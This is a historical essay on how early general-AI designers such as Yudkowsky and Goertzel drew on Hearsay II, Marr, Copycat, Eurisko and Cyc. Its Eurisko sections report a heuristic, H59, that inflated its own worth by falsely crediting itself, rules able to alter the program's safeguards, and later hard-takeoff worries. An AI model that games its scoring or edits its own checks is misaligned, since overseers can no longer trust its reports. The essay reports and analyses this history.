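# What the designers of general AI took from cognitive science, 1998–2002

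## The designers, their blueprints and what they had read

Between 1998 and 2002, a handful of people outside mainstream artificial intelligence wrote detailed designs for machines that could learn and solve problems across many domains, as people do. Researchers now call such a machine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the designers more often wrote "real AI". The two who wrote most were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who published on the web, and Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran an AI company. The human mind was the only working example the designers had, so they took ideas from cognitive science, which studies how minds handle information, and from older AI programs.

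Yudkowsky gave a very short statement of what he had taken in a post of 10 September 1998 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), was answering the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky replied with five systems and a line for each:

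- Hearsay II, a speech-understanding program: write many small procedures that respond to shared data and change it, instead of a hierarchy of procedures with private variables.
- David Marr's theory of vision: extract simple features from pixels, then extract higher features from the simple ones.
- Neural networks: let many small trainable elements catch a pattern that nobody has programmed explicitly.
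- Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell's program for solving analogy puzzles: an analogy consists of smaller bonds and groups, and links between the high-level features hold it together.
- Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering rules of thumb, or heuristics: heuristics that apply to any domain can apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves.

Yudkowsky did not think that reading a line amounted to understanding it, and he compared the lines to general relativity, whose central idea takes two sentences to state and years to grasp. He was also arguing against an opponent who had noted that Lenat himself drew the opposite lesson from Eurisko. The list is therefore good evidence of what Yudkowsky admired and weaker evidence of how his own design worked. Later in the same post he wrote that the design's major gap was symbol formation, the process by which the machine would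 acquire new concepts, and none of the five lines gives a method for it.

### Hearsay II and the blackboard

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay II in the 1970s to understand spoken requests that used a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Speech is ambiguous at every stage. A noisy sound may fit several syllables, a syllable may belong to several words, and sometimes only the meaning of the sentence shows which sound the speaker made. A program that works strictly upward from sound to word has to choose an interpretation at each stage before it has all the evidence it needs.

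The group responded by letting evidence flow both ways. Hearsay II kept all its current guesses in one shared store, the blackboard, with levels running from stretches of sound through syllables and words to phrases. Specialist procedures, called knowledge sources, read from the blackboard and wrote to it, and none called another directly. Suppose one procedure posts "papers" as a likely word. That entry triggers a grammar procedure, which posts a prediction that the next word is "by" or "on". The prediction triggers a procedure that goes back to the sound and raises or lowers the rating of each candidate. Several procedures were usually eligible to run at once, so a scheduler estimated which was most likely to help and ran that one first.

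Yudkowsky's line describes how data trigger the procedures. It omits the levels, which he mentions in his line on Marr, and the scheduler. The second omission is serious, because the small procedures do nothing useful until something decides which one runs next. Copycat also runs many small programs over a shared workspace, and Hofstadter has acknowledged Hearsay II as an influence on his work, so two of the five lessons share Hearsay II as a source.

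### AI around 2000

Symbolic AI, the older of the two main traditions, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. A semantic network, for example, stores knowledge as named nodes joined by labelled links, so "canary" might have an "is a" link to "bird". Many symbolic AI programs were written in the language LISP, in which a bare name such as "light-bulb" can serve as a node. The name helps human readers, but the program would run the same way if a programmer replaced it everywhere with a random string.

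A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following, and it is hard to work out that rule from the connections. Researchers call this approach connectionism.

By then, both traditions had mostly turned to specialized work. Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), dates the retreat from general-purpose systems to the 1970s and 1980s, after several ambitious projects had failed. In the preface to their edited book of the same name (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin quote Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, complaining in 2000 that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

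The designers felt this isolation keenly. Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, reports an estimate by Peter Voss, an entrepreneur with a design of his own, that 80 per cent of the people working in AI did not believe in general intelligence at all. Of the rest, Voss guessed, 80 per cent thought it impossible or very distant; of those still left, 80 per cent worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons; and of the last group, 80 per cent had the wrong conceptual framework. That leaves about one AI worker in six hundred. The figures are one man's impression, and they flatter him, but they help to explain why the designers tended to read older work. If hardly anyone was building whole minds, the programs worth studying were those no longer being developed. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called Eurisko the best existing example "of any AI", roughly two decades after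 Lenat wrote it.

As the designers used the term, a module is a part of a mind that is specialized for one internal job and partly separable from the rest. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI), compares modules to the heart, whose job is to supply the body with oxygen, not to chase prey. Removing the heart stops the whole system instead of leaving a slightly worse human. Modules in this sense therefore depend heavily on one another, even though each does its own job.

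A seed AI is a program that starts out less capable than a human and repeatedly improves its own design. In a November 1999 post, Yudkowsky described it as an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. Each smarter version would then carry out the next redesign, until the hardware set a limit or the machine became able to invent nanotechnology. A program that must redesign itself needs a design it can understand, so its designer has a reason to prefer some sources to others.

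### The texts

On 7 September 1998, three days before the five lessons, Yudkowsky announced a web page called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. It was 210 kilobytes long, and he said it was about half complete. It grew out of a dispute with the philosopher Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that superhuman AI would follow at once. Yudkowsky began listing the relevant properties of a self-improving program and realized that the list needed its own page. The contents included "domdules" (short for domain modules), a world-model to integrate them, and chapters on symbols, self-awareness and goals. By 10 September he had added a section on neural networks and evolutionary programming, headed "pattern-catchers". He was born on 11 September 1979, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so he wrote the five lessons the day before he turned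 19.

This first version appears to survive only in quotation. A companion page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), still exists and copies several passages from it. Yudkowsky discussed the passage on Marr in a June 1999 post.

Yudkowsky rewrote the design in 2000. Version 2.0a came out on 18 May, in time for a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, and he announced it by writing "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." A month later he described its purpose more soberly, as dividing intelligence into functions so that programmers would know what they were doing as they wrote each line of code. Version 2.2 followed in September. Much of its wording is easiest to find in *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* (Fehlinger, 2001), a long post in which Jim Fehlinger, a list member, copied out more than two dozen passages. He picked them to show that Yudkowsky was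 wavering between two views of the mind, one that treats language-like symbols as what thought is made of and one that treats them as a by-product. The extracts are verbatim and very useful, but they contain a higher proportion of remarks about symbols and language than the original does.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The following May he split *Coding a Transhuman AI* in two. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* covered the theory of how a mind works. The other half became *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which survives in full and covers how to design the goals of a machine so that it would reliably act for people's benefit, even after rewriting itself. In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per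 cent of the effort of building a seed AI, with self-improvement and friendliness taking 10 per cent each.

*Milestones for GISAI* (2001) sets out how Yudkowsky meant to go about the larger share of the work. He wanted the parts to work first in isolation and then together on a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would plan and debug every step of that thought in advance, though the machinery that carried it out would be general. They would then hand-code a symbol for "three billiard balls", delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again in a setting that made the symbol useful. He expected that forming the concept "number" unaided would be extremely difficult. He had still not filled the gap he admitted in 1998, but he had now divided the work into steps.

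LOGI is the last of the series and the most academic. Yudkowsky announced the draft in April 2002, and it survives in full. It restates the theory as five levels of organization, from code up to deliberation, and bases it on evolutionary psychology. Goertzel and Pennachin published it in their 2007 volume. Yudkowsky's design never became a program. In July 2001 his institute launched a programming language, Flare, to support the work, but cancelled it in 2003.

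Goertzel had much more running code. He had already written several books on mind and complexity, and *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) sets out his psynet model, in which a mind is a population of processes that transform one another. *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002) applies the same ideas to computer networks. Between the two books he led Webmind Inc., which set out in 1997 to turn the theory into software. At its peak, Goertzel reports, the project employed 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. The company closed in late March 2001, when the market for technology start-ups collapsed. Within weeks he forecast that, with new funding, the team would take 9 to 24 months to finish a first version that could converse and learn from experience. He saw no evidence that anyone else had "a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind", though that same year he praised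 *Creating Friendly AI*, in a line printed at its front, as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee and its director of research, preferred to define it by the conditions a mind works under, namely too little knowledge, too few resources and new tasks that can arrive at any moment. He built his reasoning program, NARS, on that definition. Wang had taken his doctorate under Hofstadter and was the only member of the group with a direct personal link to the laboratory that produced Copycat. Both he and Voss have chapters in the 2007 volume.

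### Three grades of borrowing

This report uses three terms for how a design relates to a source. A source is *cited* when a designer names it but no described component depends on it. It is *built in* when the designer names it and also gives the source's mechanism a function in the design. For Yudkowsky, this can only mean a function on paper. A *resemblance* is a likeness that a reader notices but that the designer does not point out in any text.

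Resemblances are the easiest evidence of influence to overrate. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell describe their program's architecture as "neither symbolic nor connectionist". When Fehlinger's post raised the old quarrel between the two traditions, Yudkowsky (2001) answered the question of whether his design was symbolic or connectionist with "a resounding 'No'". He knew Copycat well, but he based his answer on a different argument, that thoughts consist of concepts, concepts rest on the senses, and a classical program has only names where the concepts should be. Without further evidence, the shared rejection of both labels is only a resemblance, though Copycat influenced him in other ways.

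Applied to the five systems of 1998, the grades come out as follows.

| Source | Lesson drawn | Component of Yudkowsky's design | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay II | Small procedures respond to shared data and change it | None named; the shared world-model is the nearest thing | Cited |
| Marr's theory of vision | Extract features in layers | Domain modules, later "sensory modalities", including one for program code | Built in |
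| Neural networks | Train a pattern instead of programming it | "Pattern-catchers", as helpers inside the system | Built in, in a minor role |
| Copycat | Analogies consist of small bonds and groups | Elementary relations from which concepts grow | Built in, in part |
| Eurisko | Heuristics can improve heuristics | A background process that improves the system's own rules | Built in |

The Eurisko entry is the most stable, because the 2001 milestones assume that heuristics improving heuristics "a la Eurisko" run behind everything else. The neural network entry is the least stable, because in the passages Fehlinger copied from the 2000 version, Yudkowsky says he is instinctively suspicious of anyone who proposes to solve a problem with a neural network. The 1998 list omits several sources that are very important to the later blueprints, including research on mental imagery and the evolutionary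 psychology on which LOGI rests.

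## Eurisko: a program that revised its own rules

Of the five systems on Yudkowsky's 1998 list, Eurisko came closest to a seed AI, because its rules could rewrite one another. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the project in 1976 to get past an obstacle that had stopped his earlier program, AM. He explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that this proved much harder than he had expected.

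### AM's lucky match with mathematics

AM explored elementary mathematics. Lenat gave it 243 heuristics and a stock of concepts about finite sets, but no problem to solve. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight", meaning advice distilled from experience. Some of AM's heuristics suggested what to do next, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing it, and others tested whether the result was interesting. From these concepts and heuristics, AM reached arithmetic and the prime numbers.

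AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. One slot held the concept's definition, a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The definition of "set of sets", for example, checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. When a heuristic called for generalizing this concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, producing a test for lists of lists. AM then created a frame for the new concept and later searched for examples and regularities. It did all this by altering and running small programs, without reasoning about what sets or lists are.

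Such blind changes worked because LISP is closely related to mathematics, and many useful mathematical concepts take only a line or two of it, so a search through short programs will often find them. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". He had also given the program a head start on arithmetic by supplying the notion of a bag (a set that may contain the same element twice), which is the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

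As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page of code, and changes to code that long rarely gave anything useful. AM needed heuristics suited to the new fields it had opened. Lenat first tried treating heuristics as one more field for the same methods to explore, but the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these ran to more than a page of LISP, longer than the definitions on which the methods had already stopped working.

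### Cutting the rules into slots

His remedy was to divide the heuristics into smaller pieces. Over about six years he replaced the IF and THEN parts with dozens of narrower slots. He found them by looking for code that many rules had in common. Many rules ended by printing a message, for instance, so he created a slot for final messages and took the printing commands out of the THEN parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A heuristic in Eurisko could have slots such as these:

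| Slot | What it holds |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | A quick test of whether the heuristic might apply |
| IfTrulyRelevant | A slower test of whether it does apply |
| ThenDefineNewConcepts | Code that creates new frames, often by copying an old one and changing part of it |
| ThenConjecture | Code that proposes a conjecture |
| ThenFinallyPrint | A message to print at the end |
| Worth | A rating from 0 to 1000 |

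Splitting rules into small pieces with fixed jobs made blind editing productive again. Code in the ThenDefineNewConcepts slot, for example, has a known format and should take about ten seconds for each frame it creates. A change that stays within such limits usually produces a working rule.

Lenat also stored heuristics in the same kind of frame as sets or spaceships. The rule "if an operator has often succeeded, try to generalize it" could therefore treat another rule as the operator. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules, but Eurisko eventually defined one. It kept the class because running a rule on other rules took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Testing a new rule can mean building and testing a dozen concepts.

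### Agendas and worth

Eurisko organized its work by topic, meaning a broad field such as games or number theory. Each topic had its own agenda, a list of tasks, each with a rating and the reasons for it. The program stayed with one topic for minutes, and occasionally for days. Lenat had noticed that research fields often yield little for a while and then produce a burst of results, so a program that left a topic at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries.

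A task's rating almost always fell while it waited, because the reasons for it often stopped applying and new ones seldom appeared. To save computation, Eurisko therefore recalculated only the rating of the task at the top of its agenda. If that task now ranked below the next one, Eurisko moved it down and checked the new top task. Once it had chosen a task, it gathered the heuristics attached to the relevant concept and to that concept's generalizations, ran them within limits of time and memory, and recorded the resources each had used and the results it had produced. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible.

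Lenat (1981) logged a run on 24 March 1981 whose opening shows the cycle at its simplest. The program set up 57 kinds of slot and then turned to the concept of perfect squares. It had no recorded examples of the concept, so its next task, rated 825, was to find some.

Eurisko used worth values to record how useful things had proved. The frame for the energy gun, a weapon in a space-battle game, had two worth values. One rated energy guns as equipment, and it fell from 500 to 100 after dozens of simulated battles because enough armour made a ship immune to the guns. The other rated the frame as material for Eurisko to work on, and it fell only to 400 after attempts to draw analogies with other weapons produced nothing useful. In 1984, the journalist George Johnson used the same frame to explain the program to general readers, describing each concept as a box whose slots lead to other boxes.

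### One rule rewrites another

Lenat followed one heuristic, H12, through a full cycle. H12 had succeeded many times, so the rule about generalizing successful operators put a task on the agenda to generalize it. When that task came up, another rule replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot with OR. The new version needed only one of the conditions to hold instead of all of them, so it passed this quick test much more often. But the quick test took just as long to run, and the new version passed the slower test no more often than before, so the change had only created false alarms.

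Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in an If slot. Another prohibited generalizing an IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a broader one prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were too broad, so the program gave each one only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how each performed. The rule about AND and OR and a variant of the one about IfPotentiallyRelevant stayed permanently.

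Eurisko could also narrow a rule. One very general heuristic was to replace a procedure with a faster one that can often stand in for it. LISP has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. After collecting examples of both, Eurisko conjectured that EQ was a restricted form of EQUAL and specialized the heuristic into a rule for using EQ instead of EQUAL where possible. It also tried putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL. This should have gained nothing, but EQUAL ran faster, and the unexpected result led to the repair of a bug in the LISP system.

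Eurisko could split slots in much the same way. In circuit designs, for example, the slot for parts held dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One rule detected overfull slots and proposed dividing them, and another sorted the entries by format into gates, doped regions, channels and wires. Existing heuristics could then refer to gates alone.

### Fleets and circuits

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction game whose national tournament gave each player a trillion credits to design a fleet. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship with about ten values each, which gives some 10^50 possible designs. He entered the rules by hand as 146 frames and started the program with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be the best.

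Eurisko then ran mock battles between variant fleets. After each one, it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed several rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it designed fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight. Over time the ships became more numerous, slower and more heavily armoured, and small missiles replaced the huge guns. The program also arrived at a general rule for the game, that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet, for example, had 96 ships when the limit was 100.

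Accidents also helped Eurisko. A lifeboat once survived the defeat of its fleet because it was too small and agile to hit. Eurisko began to include such a ship in its fleets, then looked for a design that could destroy one. It also exploited quirks in the rules. Damage to a crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100 aboard, so it didn't affect the ship's ability to fight.

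Lenat had never played the game when he entered the fleet in the 1981 tournament, and he won. In a typical battle, the opponent's twenty ships sank about fifteen of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost about five. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. Later opponents resigned within a round or two. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the loopholes, and Eurisko won again with very fast ships that had no armour. Many of its specific design rules no longer applied, but its more general ones still did.

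Eurisko's wins show less about the program's independence than later admirers assumed. It spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets, and about every twelve hours Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and promoting those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone. He also reported that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, so at least one other entrant had moved in the same direction. He said the program had found loopholes in a simulation and its results were of little use to real navies.

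Circuit design was a more practical test. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported three experiments on three-dimensional microelectronic devices, which produced some new designs and design rules. Eurisko first combined regions of semiconductor and quickly rediscovered standard parts such as the MOSFET transistor, because these were short expressions in the vocabulary Lenat had supplied. Gibbons, the group's expert, judged that level too low, so they switched to combining paths of conduction. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then led to a compact device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. About one candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as long as the fleet work.

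Eurisko achieved less in mathematics. In about 500 hours of running, it produced a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of those were valuable heuristics and seven were new kinds of slot, including ThenConjecture. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Worth was supposed to measure how much a rule had contributed, and Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why H59 scored so high. After watching it closely, they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared, which raised its worth even though it had contributed nothing.

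This sort of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules could alter any of Eurisko's code, including its safeguards. Lenat finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Readable design also had limits. Eurisko kept its rules in short, labelled pieces that its developers could inspect, but they still had to watch H59 at work before they understood why it scored so high.

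In a stranger failure, Eurisko created a heuristic for deleting all machine-created heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-created, so it was among the first to be deleted, which corrected the problem.

### Critics and the recovered code

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's earlier program, to criticize AI research more broadly. They argued that researchers built large, impressive programs without always stating what theory the programs contained, which left others no stable base for further work. They considered AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. For instance, they asked how a rule could include a condition beginning "After trying to...", which refers to the program's own earlier attempts.

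Lenat agreed with their moral but wished they had used someone else's program to make the point. He accepted most of the small corrections. He explained that AM did keep a trace of its attempts, and that the 243 rules in his thesis corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some very big. He insisted that the control scheme worked as he had described it. He thought the parts that seemed obscure were the most important, because AM drew its power from writing and testing tiny LISP programs.

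The journal printed a longer treatment, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), directly after the critics' article. In it, Lenat and Brown wrote that the failure to find new heuristics had shown them why AM succeeded. This raised the question of where the meaning of a machine's discoveries lies and led them to treat the choice of representation as crucial. That is a significant concession, because if AM owed much of its success to LISP's fit with mathematics, its results are poor evidence that its heuristics would be equally productive elsewhere.

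The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Ken Haase did build a successor, Cyrano, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM had seemed to promise a generation of automated super-mathematicians, but that none had appeared. He also thought Lenat was unusual in AI for continuing to work on a program's problems after its brief fame.

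For forty years, outsiders could not check Eurisko's code because Lenat did not release it. When people asked in later decades, he said he had kept no copy. The opening post of *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a discussion on the website LessWrong, raised the possibility that Eurisko was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's movements. After Lenat died in 2023, an archive of old Stanford files removed the password from his. That November, a search for file names printed in Lenat's thesis turned up both AM and Eurisko, as White_Flame (2023) describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another programmer soon ran Eurisko with almost no changes, and seveno4, in *EURISKO*, gives instructions for running it on Medley, a revived version of the original LISP system.

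The recovery shows that Eurisko existed and ran, and the 1981 log fits the published account of its tasks and ratings. It does not yet confirm the tournament results or the 60/40 division of credit, which still rests on Lenat's word. The log dates from March 1981, three months before Lenat created the frame for the energy gun, and he did the fleet work on Xerox machines whose stored memory is probably lost. *Eurisko lives*, a thread on a forum for Traveller players, reports that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. The notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* (white-flame) say that one of the AM files is much newer than the rest and that a working copy may need an older version.

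### Eurisko as a precedent

Yudkowsky had only the published papers on Eurisko to go on. If the source code were available, he wrote, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. He considered an AI promising if it did at least one thing no human had done, since that could make it profitable, and Eurisko met this standard in both games and circuits. He thought matching Eurisko would be enough for the early stages of his plan, and that with luck his own architecture could become profitable in hundreds or thousands of fields.

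Lenat's own conclusions make that extrapolation look too optimistic. He found that automated discovery worked best in fields that people had barely explored, that a computer could simulate, and that had too many possibilities to search by hand. The field also needed plenty of good rules of thumb and a notation in which useful ideas were short. Of the fields he tried, the Traveller game and three-dimensional circuits came closest to meeting these conditions, and Eurisko did best in those two. He admitted that the argument was circular, because he had drawn the conditions from those same results. Still, the conditions suggest that success in two fields is weak evidence that the method would work in a thousand others.

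In LOGI, Yudkowsky praised Eurisko more specifically, for its decomposable heuristics (rules divided into slots), and asked why nobody had reused the idea. Haase's Cyrano, a reimplementation of Eurisko, is a partial exception, but everyone else faced practical obstacles. The code was private, and in the 2009 discussion one reader of Lenat's papers reported that after half an hour with them he still didn't know what the main loop looked like. Lenat had moved on to Cyc. Good slots had also taken years to find, and Lenat reported that Eurisko needed a new kind for about every seven heuristics it discovered, so anyone who borrowed the idea would have had to keep inventing slots or write a program that could invent them.

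### Why it ran dry

Yudkowsky also gave an explanation for why the best existing seed AI had not taken off, in a post on 5 September 1999 about a simpler self-improving program by Mike Perry. He argued that this kind of program has a limited set of heuristics, which apply to a limited set of problems and can make a limited set of improvements. Once it has made those improvements, its new heuristics may improve things faster, but not in qualitatively new ways.

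He gave three reasons. First, Perry's program did not scale. A faster computer gave the same results sooner, whereas in the chess machine Deep Blue more speed had changed the quality of play. Second, both programs were too simple and too circular, because the thing doing the improving was nearly the same as the thing being improved. Third, their heuristics were not general enough. In his own design, which he then called Elisson, the whole mind would work on one of its modules at a time. It would also have many rich, specialized modules, so that it could find an analogy for almost any process it needed to understand.

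Much of this fits the record. Eurisko's most general methods rarely produced anything useful, and Lenat wrote that its attempts to modify its own control code had always led to bugs. But the program did add rules and slots, so its stock of heuristics was not strictly fixed. Lenat, unlike Yudkowsky, thought discovery slowed when the notation no longer suited the methods that altered it, and that better slots would restart it. On this account, a modest program with a well-chosen vocabulary could keep making discoveries, whereas Yudkowsky's account implies that it would stop again unless the mind doing the redesign was much richer than the part it was redesigning. The fleet runs don't settle the question, because Lenat was pruning the rules the whole time. Yudkowsky had no results of his own, because nobody built Elisson.

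### Whether Eurisko needed safeguards

If Eurisko stopped making discoveries for these reasons, it was never close to escaping anyone's control. In a 2024 Hacker News thread, however, a commenter called thom was sure he remembered a much younger Yudkowsky warning that Lenat should have seen a non-zero chance of a hard takeoff, or sudden runaway self-improvement, when he first ran Eurisko. He dated the warning to the time of SL4 and other early mailing lists but quoted no message, so his comment is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky thought then.

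His position in 2009 is much clearer. In the discussion recorded in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, he argued that a machine whose goals must stay reliable has to modify itself precisely, based on an exact theory of the intelligence making the changes. Eurisko instead combined whatever worked. He did not think the program had gone far enough to be dangerous, but he called it a first step on a path that would end in disaster if anyone followed it to the end. Ten years earlier he had looked forward to a thousand programmers playing with the code. Another participant found the alarm premature, citing a respected 2005 machine learning paper whose test case was a simulated monkey in a playroom five squares wide.

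### Programs that evolve programs today

In 2025 and 2026 several groups, including Google DeepMind with AlphaEvolve, built systems in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. The language model takes the place of Lenat's slots. It has learned from a vast amount of existing code which changes are likely to make sense, so it can edit ordinary programs that nobody has divided into labelled pieces. The model usually stays the same during the search, whereas Eurisko's heuristics could alter one another. The scoring is still a weak point. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) treats Eurisko as an early attempt at a system that extends its own means of evaluation, and its parasitic heuristics as rules that captured the criterion used to score them. Because AM's apparent creativity came partly from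 its encoding, the paper also calls for ablation tests, in which researchers remove a component and measure what the system loses. An external test prevents H59's trick only as long as the evolving program cannot change the test or its recorded scores. Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko's code for the same reason.

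## Cyc and the case against hand-coded symbols

Lenat began work on Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The name comes from "encyclopedia", but Lenat wanted to capture the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but thought Cyc was a mistake, and he worked out much of his own theory of concepts while explaining why.

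### Why Lenat turned to knowledge

In 1983 and 1984 Lenat had blamed Eurisko's slowdown on its notation, which no longer suited the methods that altered it. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued instead that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows very little learns slowly. Eurisko was one of the largest learning programs in existence, but it knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows.

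Lenat saw two ways to supply the missing knowledge. The first was to find out everything that evolution builds into a newborn, put it into a machine with a suitable body, and raise the machine like a child. The second, which he chose, was to "prime the pump" by typing in the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer assumes readers know, after which the machine could go on learning by reading.

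Lenat expected adding knowledge to get easier as Cyc grew. In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned for people to add an entry by copying a similar one and editing it, with the program helping through analogy. If Cyc already linked medicine with warfare, so that bacteria corresponded to enemy soldiers, it would use a military rule about infiltrators to propose a medical counterpart. In a talk soon afterwards, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat reported that his team had needed four hours to diagram the medical professions and then only nine minutes for education, mostly by replacing patients with students and making similar substitutions.

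*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, went further and proposed that intelligence needs no control structure that researchers don't already have. Its main evidence was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one formula, geometry alone allowed about 43 million structures, and each body of chemical knowledge the team added cut the list, until one structure remained. But Dendral had a well-defined set of candidates to search, and it isn't obvious that everyday reasoning has one. Yudkowsky believed nearly the opposite in 1998, when he credited most of AI's progress to a few large ideas about design.

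### What Cyc contains

Cyc stores knowledge as assertions, which are sentences in a formal language based on logic. The assertion that Paris is the capital of France looks like this:

`(capitalCity France Paris)`

The first name stands for a relation and the other two for the things it relates. Rules use variables. Cognitive World, an online magazine, gives the example that if you own something, you own all its parts, which in simplified form would be:

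`(implies (and (owns ?person ?thing) (hasPart ?thing ?part)) (owns ?person ?part))`

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, listed other samples in English: people have to be awake to eat; you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

Even a simple fact can take a lot of work to write this way. In 1985 the team wanted to record that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings, and found six things this could mean. For example, the wings might be short in inches, short for a water bird, or small next to the grebe's other parts. The team meant that the wings are small for the size of the body, compared with those of other water birds. They created a kind of slot for each of the six meanings.

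Cyc at first used frames and slots much like Eurisko's. These made it awkward to express relations among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), beliefs, and statements about other statements, so the team moved to a version of predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic.

Most common sense has exceptions, and Lenat's team handled many of them by dividing Cyc's knowledge into contexts, or microtheories. Each microtheory has its own assumptions, and an assertion in it needs to hold only where those assumptions do. "You can see people's noses" belongs to a context in which there is enough light, and a context for total darkness can contain "You cannot see anything" without contradiction. Dracula is a vampire in a fictional microtheory, while the microtheory for the physical world states that vampires do not exist. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of microtheories, for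 situations such as weddings, camping trips and driving a car.

The inference engine is the part of Cyc that derives new assertions from old ones. Lenat's favourite example was a pair of sentences saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and that the news saddened Wellington. No single assertion contains the answer to which man lived longer, but a short chain of general ones leads to it. A person must know of an event to be saddened by it, and must be alive to know of it. People also live for a single unbroken stretch of time. Wellington was therefore alive after Napoleon's death, so he outlived him.

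Lenat's team originally attached a numerical certainty to each assertion. The numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing them, because builders of such systems would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to let one rule override another. Cyc came to treat each assertion as true by default, and its inference engine compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. To gain speed, the team added specialized methods for common kinds of inference and gave up the guarantee that the engine would find every conclusion that followed from the assertions.

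### Cyc in 2001

Hiltzik (2001) reported in the newspaper article *Birth of a Thinking Machine* that Cyc contained more than 1.4 million assertions, after 500 person-years of work and $50 million in spending. Lenat's company, Cycorp, had 65 employees, about 20 of them philosophers. It was about to release 5% of the knowledge base to the public as OpenCyc.

Those figures look modest beside the forecasts. In 1989 Lenat had reported half a million entries and expected about fifty million by the end of 1994, when Cyc would start learning mostly by itself. He later called the number of assertions a red herring, with some reason. One general assertion, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a type of the other, saved his team from entering a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons" for the thousand or so occupations Cyc covered. The missed date is harder to explain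 away, because people were still entering assertions by hand in 2001.

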